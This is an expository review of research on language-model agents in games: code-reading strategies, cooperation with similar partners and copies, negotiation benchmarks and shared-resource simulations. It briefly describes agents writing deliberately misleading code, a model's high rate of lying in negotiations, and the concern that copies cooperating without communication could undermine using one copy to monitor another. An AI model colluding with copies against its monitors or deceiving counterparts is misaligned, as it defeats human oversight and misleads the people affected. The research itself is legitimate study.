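| Mistral Small, with written reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names lowered the best scores only slightly, so the models were not relying on labels such as "tit-for-tat", though they may still have recognised well-known strategies by their structure. The question also has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right half the time.

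SPARC covers only part of what an agent needs to know. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates both count as cooperative, because both cooperate with a constant cooperator. But a selfish agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat and exploit the program that always cooperates, so it has to predict how each responds to defection. Models can also use readable code against its owner. Shadarevian and colleagues found that in zero-sum card games, showing a model its opponent's program improved its result by about 0.7 chips per game.

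Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and collect coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player. In each of ten stages, the agents wrote new programs after seeing the other side's previous code and the results. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing.

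The agents usually responded to their opponent's previous program when they revised their own. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found no link between the two in only 9.9% of revisions. Agents told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting others mostly added defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Agents allowed to deceive tried to exploit weaknesses more often and sometimes wrote misleading code, but they did not score much higher than their opponents.

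The researchers used the average scores to simulate which goals would spread if successful agents became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population was stable if all of its agents were deceptive or if none were.

The programs read the opponent's current code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit-for-tat, which needs only the record of past moves. Programs that play ten rounds with the same partner can cooperate without reading each other's code, so the cooperation in these games is little evidence of whether the agents can use code to trust each other. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a program would have no past moves to respond to and would have to rely on the other program's code.

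## Whether agents reason differently about a partner that decides as they do

Two copies of one model can make the same choice without exchanging messages or reading each other's code. They run the same calculation on nearly the same prompt, so one copy's decision is a good guide to the other's, although neither causes the other. This second kind of interdependence links the players' choices as well as their payoffs. It is common because many agents run on the same few models.

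Kundu and colleagues told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and tested how it responded in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

### Two ways to reason about a copy

Suppose Ana and Ben are copies that always choose alike, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. If Ana cooperates, she can expect Ben to have cooperated too, so cooperating looks better.

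The reply is that Ana's choice still changes nothing on Ben's side, so defecting remains her dominant action.

The first argument follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a high payoff. The second follows causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends the action that causes the highest expected payoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 illustrates the difference with Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take B alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a nearly perfect predictor put the million in B only if it expected the person to take B alone. EDT recommends taking B alone, since people who do so almost always find the million. CDT recommends taking both, since the contents of B are already fixed and taking A adds $1,000.

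The main argument for EDT is that people who follow it leave with more money. A defender of CDT can reply that the predictor rewarded them for being the kind of person who takes one box, and that each of them still left $1,000 behind. With copies, the defender would say that two cooperators each passed up a point by not defecting. But no member of a perfectly matched pair ever gets the 3 points for defecting alone, so it is odd to say that Ana could have had them.

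Philosophers still disagree about whether a partner's similarity gives an agent reason to cooperate. A model that defects against an exact copy of itself may therefore understand the game perfectly and accept causal decision theory, which recommends defecting. A better test of understanding is whether models that take similarity into account do so correctly.

### How similar is similar enough

A similarity score between 0% and 100% can be read in more than one way. One reading is that the score, *p*, is the chance that the partner makes the same move as the agent rather than the opposite one. Cooperating then earns 2*p* on average, and defecting earns *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, so cooperating earns more on average when *p* is above 0.75.

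On another reading, the partner makes the same choice with probability *p* and otherwise defects. Cooperating still earns 2*p*, but defecting always earns 1, so cooperating earns more when *p* is above 0.5.

| Similarity | Cooperate | Defect, if a dissimilar partner does the opposite | Defect, if a dissimilar partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
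| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The lower threshold holds as long as the dissimilar partner's move doesn't depend on the agent's, whether or not that partner defects. Cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting (2 instead of 1) when the partner follows the agent's choice, and 1 point less when the partner decides independently, whatever the partner does. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected score when the partner is more likely to follow the agent's choice than to decide independently.

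### What nine models did

Kundu and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points and said that the other agent would see the same similarity score. The final prompt defined similarity as how alike the two agents "reason and come to conclusions" on the same strategic problem. An earlier prompt said only that the model was a certain percentage "similar to your opponent", and they dropped it because models interpreted it in at least three ways. Each model answered ten times at each similarity score.

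Six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) defected at a score of 0% and cooperated every time at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The scores rose in steps of ten points, so 60% was the first score above the lower threshold and 80% was the first above the higher one.

Some models wrote out the calculation. At 40%, Qwen calculated that cooperating would earn 0.8 and defecting 1.0, gave the threshold for cooperating as 50%, and defected. At 50%, the two actions are equally good if dissimilar partners decide independently, and Kimi cooperated in one answer and defected in another.

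GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. At 100%, it reasoned that defecting was dominant for both players and that both would realize this, so both would defect. It used the similarity to predict its partner's move but not to choose its own, as an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent. Its cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero at higher scores. In one answer at 80%, it compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, which are the correct figures if a dissimilar partner does the opposite. At 100%, where the case for cooperating is strongest on either reading, it argued, as GPT-5.4 mini did, that identical reasoners would both defect. Haiku seems to have switched between the two decision theories. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every score.

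### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues also propose a formula for the kind of reasoning they saw. A Nash equilibrium assumes that when one player considers switching strategies, the others stay put. In a similarity equilibrium, each other player switches too with probability *b*, the similarity. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be a player's payoff from playing *x* against *y*. In a two-player game with the same payoffs for both, a shared strategy *s* is a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative *s*′,

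*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *b* · *u*(*s*′, *s*′) + (1 − *b*) · *u*(*s*′, *s*).

If *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, the players must choose the action that is best if everyone chooses it. In the game above, mutual cooperation meets the condition when *b* is at least 0.5, because 2 ≥ *b* + 3(1 − *b*). Mutual defection meets it when 1 ≥ 2*b*, so above 0.5 only mutual cooperation does. Many of the models behaved as the formula describes. The researchers acknowledge that whether a rational agent should behave this way depends partly on whether one accepts EDT.

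The formula also predicts that multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and doing so hardly changed the models' behaviour. Giving a player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates raises the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and lowers the threshold to 20%. A larger bonus lowers it to about 10%. With these bonuses, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10% to 30%. GPT-5.4 mini still always defected.

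This is the best evidence that some models understood the connection, because they responded to a change that affected the trade-off and ignored one that didn't. More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the formula. With high reasoning effort, it switched sharply from defecting to cooperating around a score of 50%, while with low effort it switched gradually over several scores.

Their understanding didn't carry over well to a public goods game with three players. Contributing a unit there loses the agent half a unit, and each other player who contributes adds half a unit to the agent's total. If each of the other two follows the agent's choice with probability *b*, the agent can expect to gain *b* units from their contributions, so the threshold for contributing is again 50%. Yet only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed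 more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity, the chance that both others follow is only 25%, but the agent benefits from each contribution even if the other player doesn't follow.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Gemma always went straight when told that its partner was 0% similar. Going straight is safe only if the partner does the opposite and swerves. If a score of 0% means only that the partner decides independently, Gemma risked a crash in which each player would have lost 10 points.

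### Scores that should not count

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it helps predict what the partner will do in the game. Several models cooperated without checking whether it did. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but listed it as unavailable, although they defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity at all. They might have assumed that two AI agents are probably alike, but that assumption would apply equally when the prompt didn't mention similarity.

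Kundu and colleagues then told five models which test the score came from. Seven of the ten tests were existing benchmarks on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and expert knowledge. One was a set of similarity games, and two compared random die rolls or coin tosses. The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the test was, but which test it was made little difference to how much they cooperated.

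Gemini and Claude cooperated because random numbers matched. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the matches as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched completely. People can make a similar mistake. In an experiment that Kundu and colleagues cite, people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

Changes in wording that gave the models no good reason to play differently also affected some of them. When the prompt stated how different the partner was instead of how similar (for example, 20% "different" instead of 80% "similar"), Gemini played much as before, but Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. When the prompt named a test as the source of the similarity score, Claude's cooperation rose steadily with similarity, without the earlier drop.

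A further problem is that results with real similarity scores depended on how the scores were produced. The researchers measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers on four benchmarks, and also had each model judge a partner's similarity from its answers and reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models often gave different answers. With scores based on agreement, they almost always defected and earned 1.02 points on average. When they judged similarity themselves, they gave one another high scores and earned 1.62.

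The higher payoff doesn't show that those judgements were right. Nearly all the other scores fell between 62% and 99%, including those for pairs with GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected at every score in the main experiment. A model that cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini because of such a score would probably have got a payoff of 0, while GPT-5.4 mini got 3. When the scores were based on agreement about moral questions, the average payoff was 1.73, slightly higher than with mediators in CoopEval but lower than with contracts. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls this cooperation potentially "poorly grounded" because arbitrary scores work about as well as meaningful ones.

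If the score depended on an agent's own strategy, even a follower of CDT could have reason to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players submit policies such as "cooperate if the measured difference is at most one half, and otherwise defect". If Ana replaces this policy with one that always defects, the measured difference can rise above one half. Ben's policy then defects, and she gets 1 instead of 2. Because her choice of policy causally affects Ben's action, cooperation can be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the score was fixed before the model chose, so defecting could not change it.

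### Shared reasoning or shared identity

An agent might cooperate with a copy of itself because it cares about the copy, recognises a shared name, or expects the copy to choose as it does. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment by Long and Teplica in which telling models they were playing with their own model, identified by name, changed how much they contributed to a public good. That result alone can't separate these explanations, because a copy shares both the model's identity and its reasoning.

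In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separately varied whether a partner was a copy of the model and whether its choices were linked to the model's own. Across more than 200,000 decisions, seven frontier models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the choices were linked in the same way. This suggests that the models responded to the expected match between choices, not to kinship. They also found that the same instruction to be "rational" made some model families cooperate more and others less. One possible reason is that causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices here.

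### Which theory models prefer

Researchers also ask models about decision theory directly. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as questions about what causal decision theory (CDT) recommends in a given case, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answer.

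Earlier work with this dataset found that models that understood the theories better also tended to favor EDT. Anthropic found the same among its recent Claude models. A model's understanding and its agreement with EDT both rose when it used more computation to answer. However, the attitude questions are about what an agent should do in a hypothetical case, so they don't show how a model would play. Anthropic also cites an argument that training could push models toward CDT, because many training methods reinforce actions that cause high reward.

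Claude Mythos 5's answers fit a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), better. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies of the agent and in a predictor's model of it. FDT usually recommends the same choice as EDT when an agent faces copies of itself. In 102 answers, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same choice, and it always made that choice. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it followed FDT in 10.

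One of those cases involves a letter demanding $100 million from an agent that a scandal would cost $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But paying can't prevent a scandal, and an agent known to refuse would get the letter only when a scandal had already happened. CDT and FDT therefore recommend refusing. Mythos 5 refused and gave this reasoning, which is a serious objection to EDT. But it recognised the problem, named the paper it came from, and noted which answer the paper defends, so it may have been recalling a published argument, much as a model can recall the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma.

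Anthropic measures these attitudes because models inclined toward evidential decision theory (EDT) might cooperate with their copies without communicating. That could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another.

### Inferring similarity from play

In real interactions, an agent might have to judge for itself whether a partner thinks as it does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a theory of how it could do so. The agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts, so what it learns about its own plans also informs its predictions about similar agents. This can justify cooperating with a partner that thinks the same way.

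Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that optimally planning agents built on foundation models settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. They argue that each agent infers from behaviour that its partner is similar to it, then treats its own leaning toward cooperation as evidence that the partner will cooperate.

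This could also help explain why some Claude models kept cooperating in the announced last round of Affonso's games. After nine rounds of matching choices, a model might expect its partner to match its choice in the tenth. A researcher could test this by telling the model that its partner is a program whose last move is already set to "cooperate". The model's choice would no longer be evidence about its partner's. A model that had cooperated for this reason should then defect, while one that dislikes unequal results should still cooperate.

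## Whether agents find joint gains in negotiation

In most of the games so far, agents chose from a short list of actions with stated payoffs. Negotiators have to work out the terms themselves, often without knowing what those terms are worth to the other side. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing two things, X and Y. X is worth 70 points to Ana and Y is worth 30, while for Ben the values are reversed. If they split both things evenly, each person gets 35 + 15 = 50 points. If Ana takes all of X and Ben takes all of Y, each gets 70.

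Negotiation researchers call the second approach integrative bargaining. Each side gives up what matters less to it, so the total grows from 100 to 140. In distributive bargaining, the parties only divide a fixed amount, as when they haggle over a price. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept as little as $60, any price in between creates $40 of value, and each extra dollar one side gets comes from the other.

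Both sides of the bicycle sale still do better with a deal than without one. A study in which agents negotiate only the price can therefore show whether they reach deals that benefit both sides and refuse those that don't. To show that agents look for an outcome that is better for both, a study needs at least two terms that the parties can trade against each other.

### How researchers score a deal

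The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Another is the share of the possible surplus that a deal realises. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calculates this by taking each side's gain over what it would get without a deal, adding these gains together, and dividing by the largest total gain that any deal allows.

If Ana and Ben get nothing without a deal, the even split gains them 100 of 140 possible points, or 71%. If each could get 40 points elsewhere, the same split gains them 20 of 60 possible points, or 33%. Percentages from different scenarios are therefore hard to compare. A pair may also reach a high percentage without skill, because in the first case dividing X and Y at random would also average 71%.

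The third measure is the distance to the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. On a scale from 0 for a side's worst outcome to 1 for its best, the even split gives Ana and Ben 0.5 each. The nearest point on the frontier gives one of them about 0.74 and the other 0.60, so the distance is 0.26. However, a deal that gives Ana everything is also on the frontier, because any improvement for Ben would take something from her.

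### The fixed-pie error

People often miss trades like the one between Ana and Ben because they assume that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for them. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie error. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which both parties wanted the same outcome on some issue. One in five agreements did not include that outcome.

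In the classic test for this error, each negotiator estimates what every issue is worth to the other side. Ana would make the error if she guessed that Ben, like her, values X at 70 and Y at 30. The researcher compares the estimates with the true values and can ask for new estimates later to see whether talking has made them more accurate.

A search found no published version of this test for language models, but it would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model only Ana's values, ask it to estimate Ben's before and after the negotiation, and include an issue on which both want the same thing, such as an early start date. A model that assumes their interests conflict would expect Ben to want a late date and might offer a compromise that suits neither.

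The researcher should also include a version in which Ben really does value X at 70 and Y at 30. The two sides' points then total 100 however they divide the issues, so swapping X for Y no longer helps both of them. An agent that has only memorised the advice to trade one issue for another might still accept all of Y and end up with 30 points.

### Bargaining over a single price

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), mainly from Yale University, is the largest single-price study here. The researchers had five models from 2025 buy and sell 600 products in every combination of roles, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Each side knew only its own price limit. For 400 of the products, some price would have benefited both sides. For the other 200, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was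 no deal.

When a deal could benefit both sides, OpenAI's o3 had the highest agreement rate in both roles, at 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. It also took the largest share of the surplus. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own minimum price and then lowered its price quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, using about two thirds of its remaining room to raise its offer in each round. It kept only 24.3% of the surplus and reached a deal 86.4% of the time, the lowest rate of any buyer.

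Conceding easily therefore didn't bring this buyer more deals. With only five models, we can't tell whether conceding caused the low agreement rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did much better as a seller, with an agreement rate of 94.9%.

The 200 products with no price acceptable to both sides test whether agents will agree to any deal, even a bad one. The agents mostly did not agree. GPT-4.1, the seller that accepted losing prices most often on average, did so in 2.3% of these negotiations, but in 11.5% when o3 was the buyer. Agreement changed with the payoffs, as it should. But two agents that each respect their own limit will fail to agree whenever the limits don't overlap, even if neither thinks about the other. Bergemann and colleagues also instructed the models to calculate their own result before making or accepting an offer.

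Early disclosure is easier to see in a comparison with human bargainers. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a house sale in which the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each playing against a copy of itself 100 times, settled lower:

| Bargainers | Median price |
|---|---|
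| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |

Several models representing sellers revealed the seller's minimum price early, against their instructions. This was bad for the sellers but didn't reduce the total gain, because any price in the range creates the same $10,000. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models from one company are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

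Agreement rates in such tasks are now too high to be very informative. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found that two models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of free-form negotiations. Each model took part in 30 negotiations, so the rates differ by one deal. An earlier count gave the first model a much lower rate because the software missed some of its agreements.

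### Agreeing on a quantity and a payment

Two firms negotiating a supply contract have more to discover than if they were negotiating only a price. The quantity they choose determines how much they earn together, and the payment divides that total. If 100 units would earn them $1,000 in total and 60 units would earn $800, choosing 60 units loses them $200 in joint earnings, whatever the payment.

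Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over such contracts. The buyer had private information about demand, and the seller had to infer it from the buyer's offers and replies. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own best interest given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after each move.

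The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. However, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, a deal in the third round is worth only 81% of the same deal in the first. At the discount rates Liang and Xu used, delay removed 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. They treat this as a stress test, since software agents can exchange offers quickly.

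The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 compared with 2.75) but realised more of the surplus before subtracting the cost of delay (98.9% compared with 91.0%). Liang and Xu suggest that the strongest models used rejected proposals to search for a better contract.

Negotiators can capture a high share of the surplus even when one side loses money. A contract with the right quantity and a far too high payment still scores 100%, because the payment only moves money between the firms. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

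The models also had less to find out than most negotiators do. Their prompts contained both sides' payoff formulas and the possible levels of demand, so they only had to calculate a good contract and infer one hidden fact. The results are good evidence that they can do this, but are little help in judging whether agents can discover what an unfamiliar partner wants.

### Trading across several issues

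Early benchmarks such as NegotiationArena, which Federico Bianchi and colleagues built in 2024, mostly compared final payoffs in price negotiations, ultimatum games and simple trades. A more recent benchmark by Zhu and colleagues adapts cases from business school courses and measures how much value the parties create together.

In one case, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate the terms of a job offer, and each has private priorities. Twenty-three pairs of business students realised 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. Zhu and colleagues then had copies of the same model negotiate with each other, 20 times per model. They repeated this with added software that prompted each agent to track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round:

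| Negotiators | Share of possible surplus | With tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Business students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without help, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With the added software, no model did significantly worse than the students. The software supplied no facts about the other side, so the weaker models must have been able to find better deals than they did without it.

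Two copies of one model could reach a good deal by telling each other their priorities. Honesty probably doesn't fully explain such deals, because another model judged Gemini 3 Pro to have a lie rate of 39.9% across the benchmark's transcripts. But an agent can lie about its alternatives and still be open about which issues matter most to it, and finding a trade requires only openness about those priorities.

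A more open contest had similar results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, agents that seemed warm reached more agreements and created more value where the parties could trade across issues. A warm agent may ask better questions, reveal more or concede more easily, so this result doesn't show where the extra value came from.

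People and models can also create similar amounts of value in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, though other players rejected many of them. People and language models earned about the same overall, but the paper describes the models as more conservative traders.

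### Knowing the other side's priorities

The closest experiment to the fixed-pie test is a simulated car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave the buyer and seller random private priorities and ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. Depending on the condition, neither side, one side or both sides received a ranked list of what the other valued. The researchers mainly used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

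A second model extracted the negotiators' stated beliefs about the other side from their chains of thought. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs were correct. The list was in their prompt, so this mostly shows that they had read it. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, but they could have guessed some answers from their roles, such as that a seller wants a higher price.

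This table shows the average results, where 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 its ideal deal:

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The informed seller gave the buyer more of what it wanted but did not ask for anything in return. Buyers got their preferred option in 63% to 91% of conflicts over features such as the model or interior. But the final price differed by no more than about $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

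Cosentino and colleagues judge the agents by whether knowledge helps the side that has it. The two sides' combined payoff matters more for joint gains, and it rose slightly. In a second experiment, informing both sides also cut the average distance to the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents seem to give the other side what it values but often don't get what they value themselves.

Even the improvement in the total is uncertain. In the second experiment, informed pairs failed to agree 13% of the time, compared with 5% for uninformed pairs. If failures count as zero, the average total is about 1.01 for informed pairs and 1.05 for uninformed pairs. The difference in failure rates may be due to chance, because uninformed pairs failed 13% of the time in the first experiment under the same conditions.

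The researchers then required agents to name something to give and something to demand before every offer. This didn't bring deals closer to the frontier, and failures among informed pairs rose from 13% to 20%. The software in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark may have worked better because it tracked the other side's preferences and set goals from round to round, while this template only structured the next offer. The two experiments also used different models and scenarios, which could explain the difference.

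### When it is safe to reveal what matters

Disclosing priorities can create value, but it is risky. If Ana reveals that she cares most about X, Ben could pretend to care most about it too and offer her only 60% of X while keeping all of Y. Ana would get 42 points, less than she would get from an even split, and Ben would get 82. Both may therefore hide their priorities and miss a deal they would prefer.

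Yang and Nyarko tested a way around this problem with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 privately interviewed both parties after they agreed on a deal, then proposed a revised one that took effect only if both accepted. A buyer who needs the domain quickly might hide the deadline while haggling, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is settled, mentioning the deadline is much less risky, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

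Participants adopted the revised deal 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which people's own agreements almost never contained. Earlier negotiation software had much less success. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal later improved it.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of joint gain, because people may misjudge a proposal or accept it out of politeness. But participants could keep their original deal, and their bonuses depended on how much the final agreement benefited them, so most of the proposals probably helped.

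GPT-4.1 did worse than the business students when it bargained for one side, but it regularly improved other people's deals as a neutral adviser. The scenarios differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that such a model is better at working out a good trade after hearing from both sides than at learning the other side's interests while protecting its own.

High efficiency between agents can therefore have several causes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites research by Kirshner and colleagues in which agents were more eager than people to agree, which raised efficiency but could also make the division less equal. A researcher could separate insight from disclosure by running the same multi-issue negotiation with and without messages. Without messages, an agent would have to infer the other side's priorities from the offers that side makes and rejects. Liang and Xu removed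 messages from their supply negotiations and found that this changed how the surplus was split. For example, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when GPT-5-mini played itself.

### Markets with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without further human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

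Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, some people had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The other side lost whatever Opus gained on price, so these differences are evidence of bargaining skill but not of joint gains. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which could have created value for both sides. Instructions to bargain aggressively did not significantly change prices or the chance of a sale.

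An agreement is a joint gain only if it benefits the people the agents represent. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. The agents had only a short interview to work from, and nobody could correct them during the negotiations.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Employees and their agents also ranked ten books separately. They agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

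## Groups of agents, open-ended settings and effects on outsiders

An agent with one partner can respond to an uncooperative move by withholding cooperation from that partner. This is harder in a group, because an agent that stops contributing to a shared pool also hurts the members who did contribute. An agent in a group also has to predict many choices instead of one, and in real work it has no payoff table. Experiments with groups, and with situations described in ordinary language, show how far the results from two-player games apply in these settings.

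### Sharing a lake

Many group experiments build on GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month for 12 months, they privately choose how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, so the group can sustain that catch indefinitely.

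An agent that takes one extra ton lowers the next month's stock by 2 tons. If all five agents then share the cut needed to refill the lake, each gives up 0.4 tons. The greedy agent gains 0.6 tons overall, while the other four lose 0.4 each, so the group loses one ton.

The best model of 2024 sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and groups did worse when their members could not communicate. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much.

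Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Large models kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing, while smaller ones failed unless the prompt gave the maximum the group could take without shrinking the stock. This suggests that the smaller models failed more because they couldn't calculate this limit than because they were unwilling to take less, although they may have just copied the number from the prompt. In mixed groups, strong models led weaker ones to behave more like them.

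Newer models still fail often when the rules are harsher. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where an agent that can't obtain 7 fish per round is permanently eliminated. The five agents together needed 35 fish and could safely take 50, but all five survived all 12 rounds in only 52.5% of runs. The figure rose to 75% when agents could also write and vote on laws, but this difference may be due to chance, given the number of comparisons Rehm made.

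### Predicting how many others will join

Some choices become more attractive as more people make them, such as joining a messaging service. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, illustrate this network effect with scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. A scholar who attends gets

θ + β*N* − *p*,

where θ is what the trip is worth without company, *N* is the number of others who attend, β is the value of each of them, and *p* is the price. Suppose six scholars have values of θ from 1 to 6, β is 0.5, and the price is 4.4. Scholars 5 and 6 gain even if nobody else comes. Scholar 4 can work this out and gains 0.6 by joining them, after which scholar 3 gains 0.1. Scholar 2 would lose 0.4 and stays at home. Everyone who reasons this way expects four people to attend, and four do.

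Liu and colleagues gave 50 GPT-5 agents different values of θ and asked them to predict attendance at several prices. Without any history, the agents expected too few people at low prices and too many at high ones. Their typical error was 6.7 people when β was 0.25 and 14.0 when it was 0.75.

Attendance is harder to predict when β is high because each newcomer attracts others. With β at 0.75, if a lower price brings in one more agent, that agent attracts 0.75 of another on average, who attracts more in turn, for a total of 4. With β at 0.25, the total is about 1.3. An agent that follows this chain for a step or two will underestimate how much attendance changes with the price, which would produce both kinds of mistake.

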